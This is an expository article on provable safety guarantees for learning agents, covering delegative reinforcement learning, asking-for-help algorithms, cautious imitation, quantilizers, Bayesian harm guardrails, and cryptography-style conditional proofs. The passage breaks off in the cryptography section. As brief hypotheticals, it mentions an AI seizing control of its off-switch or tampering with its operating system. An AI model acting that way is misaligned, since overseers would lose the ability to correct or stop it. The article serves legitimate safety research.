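# Provably safe idealised learning algorithms and practical methods whose guarantees rest on conjectures

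## What a guarantee for a learning algorithm says

A learning algorithm uses data to determine how a system behaves. One algorithm might adjust a spam filter to fit mail that has already been sorted, while another adjusts the billions of numerical weights in a large language model until it predicts text well. Because the system's behaviour depends on the data as well as the code, nobody can find out what the finished system will do just by reading the code that trained it. Learning theory is the mathematical study of these algorithms. It typically produces guarantees, which are theorems that an algorithm will, under stated conditions, achieve at least a certain level of performance after a certain amount of experience.

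A guarantee of safe behaviour would be very valuable, but the learning algorithms about which mathematicians can prove strong results cannot be run at a useful scale. Nobody has a comparable proof about deep learning, the large-scale training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's leading AI systems. One proposal is to build a practical algorithm that resembles the proved one. Another is to prove the practical system safe on condition that a few precise, heavily studied conjectures are true. Modern cryptography relies on roughly this kind of conditional proof.

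Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, has built a research programme around this problem. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she looks for a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn about the world and make plans in it. In her view, a proof is useful because people then only have to ask whether the theorem's premises hold, rather than defend a long string of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated premise. She doesn't claim that a proof would bring certainty.

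### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this sort has four parts. The first is a hypothesis class, which is the set of possible worlds or rules that the learner searches for the right one. The second is a set of assumptions about the world, and often about the humans involved. The third is the property that the algorithm will have if the assumptions hold. The fourth is the amount of data and computing time the algorithm needs, and sometimes the amount of human attention. "Provably safe" describes only the property, and most of the disputes are about the other three parts.

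One example is a theorem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019). Reinforcement learning is learning by acting and receiving numerical rewards, and in this version the agent may hand any decision to a human adviser. The hypothesis class is a finite list of candidate worlds, each with finitely many states and each paired with a guess at how the adviser behaves. The theorem assumes that the true pair is on the list, that the adviser never makes an irrecoverable mistake, and that in every situation the adviser has at least some fixed small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. Under these assumptions, it bounds both the reward the agent loses by not knowing at the start which pair is true and the number of questions it asks the adviser. Once the planning horizon is long enough, making it ten thousand times longer multiplies the bound on total lost reward by a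 thousand and the bound on questions by ten. The theorem does not bound computing time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides a guarantee differently, into a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies the proof connecting them. This division suits cases where someone already has the world model. A learning guarantee has to cover the period before the agent knows which world it is in, when much of the danger occurs.

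These guarantees concern safety only once someone chooses what to score. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a sympathetic outsider's account, gives a deliberately silly example: if the objective is "don't kill anyone", then a proof that the algorithm scores well is a proof that it won't kill many people. The account expresses doubt that real failures can be ruled out so easily. A proof of a high score is supposed to rule out, for example, an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch, because such an AI would score badly. But if a future system learns by planning and directing its own thoughts, one may have to rule out such misbehaviour before proving anything about its score. A theorem about an agent's official outputs also doesn't cover an agent that interferes with the operating system it runs on.

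### Regret, and two worlds that no agent can master

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and over T steps

Regret(T) = expected reward of the best policy for the true environment − expected reward of the learner.

A regret bound is an upper limit on regret. Theorists want a bound that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows as the square root of T, the learner loses about 1,000 units of reward over a million steps, or a thousandth of a unit per step. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing reward at the same rate and, in the relevant sense, hasn't learned.

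In some worlds that is unavoidable. A trap is a state that lowers the reward an agent can attain and that the agent cannot leave. Suppose there are two possible worlds and two actions. In world 1, action A leads to a state with reward 1 for ever, and action B leads to a state with reward 0 for ever. In world 2 it is the other way round. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

Let p be the probability that the agent's policy picks A on the first step. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so p is the same in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is about (1 − p)T in world 1 and about pT in world 2. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives T/2 in both worlds, while always choosing A gives zero in world 1 and T in world 2. A better algorithm or more computation makes no difference, because the agent learns which world it is in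 only by making a choice it can't reverse. If each state had an exit, the agent could try A, look at the reward and switch if necessary, losing only a step or two of reward however large T is.

The difficulty therefore comes from irreversibility rather than ignorance itself, and most of the classical theory assumes it away. Kosoy explains that theorists either assume that the environment has no traps, or divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or disregard earlier disasters when they calculate regret. If earlier disasters are disregarded, algorithms with good regret over sufficiently general classes of environment eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they learn by trying things. That is tolerable for a video game, but not for surgery or for an expensive spacecraft that no simulator represents faithfully. Solving the two-world example requires knowledge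 that the agent doesn't have at the start, and one way to get it is to ask a human for help.

Even a world without traps can be very slow to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent types an n-bit password into a terminal, gets nothing until the password is right, and may start again after each failure. No mistake is fatal, but finding a random password takes about 2^(n−1) attempts on average, or some 550 billion for 40 bits. The rules are short and the password adds only n bits, so a world that is simple to describe can still take a very long time to learn.

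### Realizability

The theorem above assumes realizability, which means that the learner's hypothesis class contains the true world. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. It does very well when realizability holds, because evidence accumulates for the true hypothesis and against the false ones. If the true world is not in the class, the learner may still become confident in one of its hypotheses, but the theorem no longer covers what it does.

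The assumption almost inevitably fails for an agent in the real world. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that a complete description of the world would include the computer running the agent, and so would have to contain itself. The problem is worse with two agents: if Alice models Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes. An agent with limited computing power can also use only hypotheses that take little computation to simulate, and simulating the world takes a lot.

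Theorists have weaker results for the unrealizable case. One kind of regret bound adds an extra term proportional to the number of steps, T, and to the distance between the true world and the nearest hypothesis. The bound weakens gradually as that distance grows, but even a small mismatch adds up over time. If it adds a thousandth of a unit per step, the extra term reaches 1,000 units after a million steps and keeps growing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists results of this form only for restricted settings, and says the unrealizable case is much less well understood for reinforcement learning than for ordinary prediction. Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the others entirely open.

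### How many examples a finite class needs

Making the hypothesis class enormous may secure realizability, but the oldest and simplest guarantee in learning theory weakens as the class grows.

Take a finite class H of rules for labelling things, and suppose that one of the rules is exactly right. The learner sees m correctly labelled examples, which come independently from a single source, and outputs any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, so the chance that any bad rule at all survives the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To hold this chance to δ or less, it is enough that

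m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A modest neural network might have 10^9 weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^10 bits in total. There are then at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) different networks in the class, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10^10. For an error rate of one in a hundred (ε = 0.01), the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^12 examples, or roughly 1,100 per weight. Almost all of these are due to the size of the class. Cutting the chance of failure to one in a million adds only about 1,400 examples.

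A person labelling one example every second would need about 35,000 years. Some collections of text contain trillions of words, but the words in a document are not independent draws, so the theorem doesn't apply to them without modification.

The bound gives a number of examples that is enough for learning to succeed, but a network trained on fewer may succeed or fail. The bound also does not use any properties specific to neural networks. It allows for a learner that picks the worst of all the networks that fit the data, whereas training strongly favours some of them over others, in ways that are poorly understood. It counts two settings of the weights as different even when they compute the same function. Roughgarden (2019) lists neural-network training among the problems for which worst-case analysis is too crude to give useful guidance, and argues for theorems that take the properties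 of realistic inputs into account. Tighter bounds for deep networks exist.

The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to find a network that fits. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described theorems showing that this can be infeasible for any algorithm on arbitrary data, even when some setting of the weights would fit perfectly. Yet training succeeds on real problems, presumably because the real world has some general property that makes it learnable. Perhaps it comes in parts that can be studied separately, but nobody has described the property mathematically.

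The most serious limitation for safety, though, is that the guarantee covers only the average error rate. An error rate of 1 per cent permits 10,000 errors in a million decisions and puts no limit on how bad any of them may be. Reducing the rate to one in a million would, by the same formula, require 1.1 × 10^16 examples. The guarantee also applies only to new cases from the same source as the training examples. *Learning Theory*, a statement of research priorities from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns models that do well on their training objective and then act unsafely because the inputs have shifted or an adversary has chosen the worst possible prompt. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wanted a different kind of guarantee, that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes at all. They could point to a precedent in existing learning theory, but this is a far stronger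 property than a low average error.

### Ways of being impractical

People often say that the algorithms with good proofs are "impractical", and the word covers several unrelated defects.

The extreme case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those whose predictions experience refutes, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the programs that remain. No computer can run it, because some programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which. Some uncomputable quantities are still "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability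 of AIXI* that AIXI as usually defined is not even limit computable, partly because it is hard to recognise an exact tie between two actions. A version that accepts nearly optimal actions is limit computable, given a suitable definition of long-run value. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for an ideal that is supposed to guide practical research.

A fast enough computer would not make AIXI safe, either. AIXI is optimal on average over all the worlds it considers, but these include both worlds in the two-world example, so it has no useful regret bound. Kosoy told Petillo that AIXI would be very unsafe if someone could run it, because everything would depend on giving it the right goal.

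Other algorithms are computable but impractical. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a variant of AIXI limited to programs below a certain length and running time, but there are about 2^1,000 programs of up to 1,000 bits, far too many to try. Traps make planning hard even in much smaller problems. If an agent is unsure which of a few small, deterministic worlds it is in, and those worlds may contain traps, even approximating its best plan is NP-hard. This means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

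Efficient algorithms with proven guarantees exist for worlds with few states and no traps. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, so a hundred objects with ten possible conditions each already give 10^100 states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions some richer classes that remain feasible, but describes them as still too limited to represent the real world in any detail.

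A guarantee may also require more human input than people can provide. In the 2019 result, the upper bound on the number of questions to the adviser grows slowly with the planning horizon, but roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. Having a thousand times as many hypotheses raises the bound by a factor of more than 30,000. Each extra bit in the description of a world doubles the number of possible descriptions, so if the actual number of questions came close to the bound, a hypothesis class rich enough to be interesting would require more answers than any adviser could give.

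The assumptions may also be false. Leike and Hutter call realizability a rather weak assumption for AIXI, because its class of worlds is so large. Kosoy answers that even this class leaves out any world containing another AIXI. An adviser who never makes an irrecoverable mistake, even in situations no human has met before, is also a considerable idealisation. This defect differs in kind from the others, because faster computers and better algorithms can shorten a long computation but can't correct a false assumption.

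### Three routes to practice

Petillo asked Kosoy, in effect, how such theory could apply to the systems people build, and she described three ways.

One route is to develop a theory of deep learning, or at least some strong conjectures about it, and combine this with the theory of agents. The combination would give proofs, or strong arguments, about systems built with deep learning. If the conjectures remain unproved, the result is a guarantee modulo conjectures, a theorem of the form "if these stated conjectures are true, the system has this property". Another route is to use the theory to develop entirely new learning algorithms that people understand from the ground up, instead of deep learning. This would be the cleanest outcome, but the new algorithms would have to match the performance of methods that engineers have been refining by trial and error for many years.

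The remaining route is for the case where no good theory of deep learning arrives. Researchers would have idealised algorithms with rigorous arguments for their alignment, and practical algorithms that resemble them but about which nobody can prove much directly. Kosoy's example is Q-learning and deep Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every action in every state, corrects the entries as rewards come in, and has a solid mathematical theory. For most interesting problems the table would be impossibly large, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the entries instead. The network version is clearly based on Q-learning, and its designers had good reason to expect it to work. But the proof for Q-learning doesn't cover it, because that proof concerns a table in which correcting one entry leaves all the others unchanged, and a neural network has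 no such table.

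## The case for learning from idealised algorithms that are proved safe

Q-learning came before deep Q-learning, and people who favour modelling practical systems on provably safe idealised algorithms hope that safety can develop in the same order. Theorists would first find out which ingredients make an idealised agent safe, and engineers would then build those ingredients into systems that can run.

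Kosoy argues for starting with theory mostly because test results are hard to extrapolate. A test result describes only the system tested. The next system may be larger, have a different architecture and operate in untested settings, and without some account of why the old system behaved as it did, it is hard to be confident that the result carries over. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls data insufficient by itself for this reason, but she thinks theory and experiment together can be very powerful, even when the theory can't make numerical predictions on its own.

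Extrapolation matters especially for the systems she has in mind. She told Petillo that making a harmless AI isn't enough, since a program that does nothing is harmless. Somebody may eventually build a dangerous superhuman AI, and she wants systems strong enough to defend against it. They would have to be better than people at modelling the world and at long-term planning, and those abilities are far beyond anything a language model can learn by imitating human text. She thinks it is extremely unclear whether a model's good behaviour would carry over to systems with those abilities.

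She also argues that any aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand creates a dilemma for AI designers. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If an AI has it, its designers don't know how or why, and the AI is probably misaligned, because only a small share of possible goals are acceptable. A critic could reject the second half, since engineers often get things to work before they have a theory of them. Kosoy's own analogy is with engines, which are much easier to reason about with the concepts of heat, work and temperature. But steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat and work, although many boilers exploded.

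Even when an algorithm is proved safe, people still have to deal with doubts about the proof's assumptions. Kosoy compares this with a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Checking the assumptions of a theorem about AI might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a more modest case in his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He says the best outcome would be a proof that a practical system is safe, but that real applications are often too complicated for one. Theory can still supply what he calls "conceptual signposts" for practical work, provided the mathematical model captures the central difficulty and researchers justify each assumption carefully.

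### Handing dangerous decisions to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's answer to the problem of traps, the agent can hand a decision to an adviser and see what the adviser does and what happens next. Kosoy calls an adviser "ε-sane" if the adviser never enters a trap and always has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A sane adviser can still be quite bad at the job. For example, where no action is dangerous, an adviser who chooses at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions.

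The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The agent begins with equal belief in each of N hypotheses. Every hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser chooses them.
2. At the start of each interval of time, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still in play. If the adviser would never take this action according to any one of them, the agent hands the decision over. Otherwise it acts.
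4. After each step, it updates its beliefs on the new state and on the adviser's choice, if there was one. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The third step is the crucial one. A sane adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. The agent can therefore use its beliefs about the adviser to establish that an action is safe without trying it.

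The agent also has to stop asking the adviser at some point, and the proof that it does relies on a limit to how much it can learn. Usually the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree about the adviser. Hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the adviser would never take the proposed action, while others, also with a combined probability of at least η, imply that the adviser takes it with a probability above ε. Kosoy shows that the information the agent can expect to gain from delegating in this case is at least of the order of ηε. The agent can't expect to gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty, ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N / (ηε).

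In the regret bound, γ is a discount factor. A reward n steps ahead counts for γ^n of its value, which gives the agent a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and γ close enough to 1,

regret < C × [N^6 × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

A is the number of actions, t measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent eventually does better than a mediocre adviser. An agent that always delegated to the adviser would be safe but might never do well.

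This bound is far from practical. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, with ε = 0.1, t = 1 and, generously, C = 1. The bracket is then about 9.2 × 10^7 and its fourth root about 98, so the bound doesn't fall below a tenth until the horizon reaches roughly 9.2 × 10^11 steps. At one decision a second, that is about 29,000 years. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

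The safety is also not absolute, because the agent discards unlikely hypotheses and the true one may be among them, with a probability of at most about η × N. Discarding them lets the agent take calculated risks. If it refused to act whenever any hypothesis, however unlikely, implied danger, it would ask too often. The designer has to fix a planning horizon in advance and choose η and the length of the intervals to suit it.

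### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, but a surgical robot never meets the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of possible worlds with a notion of similarity. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and a mentor can show the agent what to do with it. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. It never observes these chances, only whether a catastrophe happened.

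The main assumption is local generalization. Suppose the agent is in state s but takes the action the mentor would take in another state s′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs by at most L × distance(s, s′) from the chance it would have if it took the mentor's action for s, where L is a fixed number. The mentor's advice for one state is therefore nearly right in similar states and becomes less reliable as the states grow more different.

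This is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose their construction has a million rounds, L = 1, and inputs spread evenly along a line of length 1 divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest, and takes the risky action about 450,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe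 is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour may follow any pattern. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which captures how freely a class of policies can produce arbitrary patterns of choices. The result also requires inputs that are not too concentrated, or else a stricter measure of complexity.

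Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove the latest version of the theorem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It covers an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. They know of no earlier proof of a regret guarantee of this kind. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices and occasionally checks a prediction by asking. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a state within a set distance of the current one where it has already asked about an unfamiliar case and the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks for help and does what the mentor does.

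The proof balances how often the agent errs against how much harm each error can do. With one-dimensional states, a hundred million steps and L = 1, the agent asks for help about a million times and departs from the mentor's choice about a hundred times, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The familiarity threshold is 1 in 10,000, so each departure adds at most that much to the risk of an irreversible error, and together they add at most about 1 in 100. An irreversible error can lose at most the reward from all the remaining steps, so the total expected loss is at most about 1 per cent of the reward available. This percentage shrinks as the run gets longer.

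The number of steps needed becomes impractical as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so per step they shrink only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing that factor to a tenth takes 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10^22 in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are only barely better than linear when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent some data at the start would help, since it would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking.

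Similarity is also hard to measure. Plaut and colleagues discuss an X-ray on which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would violate local generalization, and a better one would place the two cases far apart. The agent needs exact distances within the right representation, even if it doesn't know the representation itself. This amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, and Plaut reports that several established methods did no better than asking for help at random in a simple video game.

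Plaut's theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its adviser. But Plaut's agent doesn't need probabilities over possible worlds. Updating those probabilities exactly is intractable unless the set of worlds is small or specially structured.

A theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026), which Plaut summarises, covers the case where no mentor is available. The agent can either follow a policy it learned in training or abstain, which always earns zero. It ventures gradually outwards from familiar states, and its average regret per step goes to zero if rewards change smoothly with the distance between states and the states are drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent still relies on somebody knowing that abstaining is safe.

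### Imitating a person, and asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that uses neither rewards nor a measure of similarity, and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. The world may work in any way and never restarts. One example is a sales representative who emails potential clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client or simulate one well enough to practise on. The demonstrator may behave randomly and change over time. The only assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class of policies that can be listed one by one, such as all programs that run in linear time.

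The imitator assigns a probability to each model of the demonstrator and ranks the models from most to least probable. It shortlists each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

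Suppose two models are on the shortlist. One assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator going left and 0.3 to going right, and the other assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with the remaining 0.3. It would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and would always ask if they disagreed completely.

The safety argument requires the true model to stay on the shortlist. Evidence can count against the true model only through bad luck, and by a standard result in probability, the chance that the model's probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. So if α is no more than δ times that starting value, the true model stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − δ. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the demonstrator's prior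 probability, which requires an estimate of that prior.

As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own initiative, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Including the times it asks and the demonstrator acts, an action's total probability is at most (1 + the probability of asking) times the demonstrator's. If the first model in the example is true, the demonstrator goes right with probability 0.3, and the combined system with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. These small increases could accumulate over a long run, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and they bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Because the theorem applies to every such event, nobody needs to list the dangerous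 ones beforehand.

They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 3^12 = 531,441 models of the agent's taste, and a client quits when the recommendations clearly don't come from the right distribution. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. A recommendation was due in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of them. If all the models started with equal probability, the chance of the true one ever leaving the shortlist was below 1 in 100 million. But half a million models is a tiny class, and this one was built to include the true model.

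Imitation also limits what the system can do. Kosoy's objection to relying on language models applies here too, because an accurate copy of a person is no better than that person at defending anyone against a superhuman AI.

### Taking a little more risk than a person would

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to improve on a base policy while limiting the added danger. The designer supplies the base policy, such as a model of how people act, and a utility function that scores actions. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, which may well exploit any flaw in the utility function. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

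Suppose actions also have a cost, never negative, that the utility function leaves out. Taylor's theorem is

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

The proof takes a few lines. The quantilizer chooses only from a set of actions whose total probability under the base policy is q, and it multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q so that they add to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so no expected cost can rise by more than that factor. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand.

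The limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, and however wrong the utility function is. It is reached when every disastrous action is among the top-scoring hundredth, as one would expect if the flaw in the utility function rewards disasters. Taylor also showed that, when only the average cost under the base policy is known, no other policy with the same worst-case limit has a higher expected utility.

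The bound can become useless on long or hard tasks. If an agent quantilizes each of several successive choices separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. Three choices at q = 0.01 give a factor of a million, so if one in a million such sequences from the base policy ends in disaster, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1, which is no protection. The agent could instead treat the three steps as a single plan and quantilize once, but it must then evaluate whole plans drawn from the base policy. On a hard task, q itself may have to be tiny. If only one in a billion of a person's attempts would solve some scientific problem, reliably finding such an attempt takes a q of about one in a billion, which again makes the bound useless.

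The remaining weak point is the base policy. The theorem's bound is a multiple of the base policy's disaster rate, and a learned imitation of people may have a higher rate than the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues' result addresses this problem, but only for an imitator that can ask for help.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A different design leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues studied the mathematics of such guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

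Bengio and colleagues look for the most cautious theory about the world among those that are still plausible, and use its estimate of risk as a bound. Averaging the predictions of many theories, weighted by their probabilities, can hide a danger. Suppose a theory with a probability of 1 per cent implies certain disaster and all the others imply none. The average risk is 1 per cent, but if the unlikely theory is true, the real risk is 100 per cent.

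For data that arrive in any order and depend on one another, the argument is the one that keeps the true model on the imitator's shortlist. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. A guardrail that considers every theory above this level is then considering the true one, and so

probability of harm under the true theory ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

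If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, the guardrail has to take into account every theory with a current probability of 1 in 100,000 or more. Any of these theories can veto an action. Evidence will gradually eliminate most of the false ones. But two theories may fit everything that has happened so far equally well and differ only about an action that nobody has tried. More evidence of that kind can't distinguish them, so the veto stays. This is the two-world problem again, and the guardrail resolves it by blocking the action, even if the action is safe.

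*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own. One part would generate theories of the world, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use the system for research and also as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, which is the probability that the 2024 bound addresses. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

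Scientist AI is a research plan, and the theorem covers only one of its functions under ideal conditions. In practice, neural networks would have to approximate the probabilities of the theories. The proposal relies on this approximation improving with more computing power, so that more capable versions would also be more trustworthy. The 2024 bound holds for exact probabilities and doesn't show how fast the approximation would improve, or whether it would improve first on the theories that matter for safety.

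### What the proofs have in common

Most of these algorithms share a similar pattern that an engineer could copy. The system considers several hypotheses, takes account of the most cautious of the plausible ones, and defers to someone or something trusted when the hypotheses disagree. Plaut's version instead defers when a case is far from familiar ones. The quantilizer has no hypotheses and stays close to behaviour that people already trust.

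Every guarantee except the harm bound relies on a person, a base policy or a safe fallback. The harm bound instead needs a definition of harm that its theories can apply. Kosoy's adviser must never make an irreversible mistake. The guarantees for Plaut's mentor, Cohen's demonstrator and Taylor's base policy are relative, so they are only as good as the person or policy they refer to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that if no mentor for some application is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should automate it. Even a careful person's record may be a poor guide to how well they would advise a machine, because it comes from situations that people get into and from work done at human speed.

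The guardrail and all the learning algorithms with a teacher except the quantilizer need a class that contains the truth, whether that is a world, a theory or the teacher's policy. A larger class is more likely to contain it, but makes the Bayesian methods more cautious. Each extra bit needed to describe the truth typically halves its starting probability. A 1,000-bit theory would start at about 1 in 10^301, and a system that must not overlook it also has to consider a vast number of false theories that are just as probable. Until the evidence rules them out, the imitator will ask the teacher about nearly everything and the guardrail will block nearly everything.

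The proofs also assume exact calculation, of probabilities in the Bayesian algorithms and of distances in Plaut's. These algorithms act on the extreme member of a set rather than on an average, in which an error might be small or cancel against another. The guardrail takes the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model on its shortlist gives to an action, and Kosoy's agent hands over if even one hypothesis implies that the adviser would refuse. Leaving a hypothesis out of such a set can lower the estimate of harm or remove a reason to ask, but can never do the opposite, so an approximation that only overlooks hypotheses can err only towards acting.

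## The case for resting safety on a few conjectures, as cryptography does

Delegative reinforcement learning, the cautious imitator and the Bayesian guardrail all have safety proofs, but nobody can run them exactly at a useful scale. Cryptographic schemes run in a fraction of a second on an ordinary phone and protect bank transfers and private messages, but nearly every proof that such a scheme is secure rests on an unproved conjecture. Some AI researchers would like to make the same compromise, proving that the systems engineers actually build are safe if a few unproved premises hold.

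### Security as a game

Cryptographers define "secure" by describing a game against an adversary. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. In the standard game for these schemes, the adversary chooses messages one after another and receives a valid signature on each. It wins if it can then produce a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. Such a definition has to specify how much access the adversary has to the system and what counts as a failure, as Moni Naor explains in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003).

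The scheme is secure with n-bit keys if no adversary that runs for at most time t wins with probability greater than ε. This definition covers every program within the time limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The definition needs a time limit because an adversary with unlimited time could try every key. A few tasks are exceptions. The one-time pad, for example, encrypts each message with a new random key of the same length, and no amount of computing breaks it. For almost everything else, Naor says, the hardness "must be assumed rather than proved".

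Cryptography rests on conjectures because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an efficient program can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient program can check. An efficient program can check a guessed secret key against the public key, so if P = NP, an efficient program could also find the key. A proof that a signature scheme is secure would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

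Cryptographic keys are chosen at random, so cryptography needs a problem that is hard on nearly all random inputs. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish that such a problem exists. It would show only that, for some problems in NP, every efficient program fails on some inputs.

Barak (2013) explains in *Structure vs Combinatorics in Computational Complexity* why this gap is difficult to close. Computer scientists usually use a reduction to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. A reduction proves that any method of solving the first problem could be turned into a method of solving the second. The usual kind translates each input of the second problem into a longer input of the first. If 100-bit inputs become 110-bit inputs, the translation produces at most one in 1,024 of the possible 110-bit inputs. A program that solves 99.9 per cent of the possible inputs could still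 fail on every one the translation produces, so the reduction doesn't show how hard a random input is.

### Square roots and factoring

Cryptographers therefore start from a specific problem that seems to be hard on random inputs. The best-known example is factoring, where the task is to find two large random primes p and q given their product N.

Arithmetic modulo N keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. Squaring a number modulo N is easy. Finding a square root is also easy for anyone who knows N's prime factors, p and q, but for everyone else it is as hard as factoring N. Michael Rabin based a public-key system on this fact in 1979, and the proof of it is short enough to give in full.

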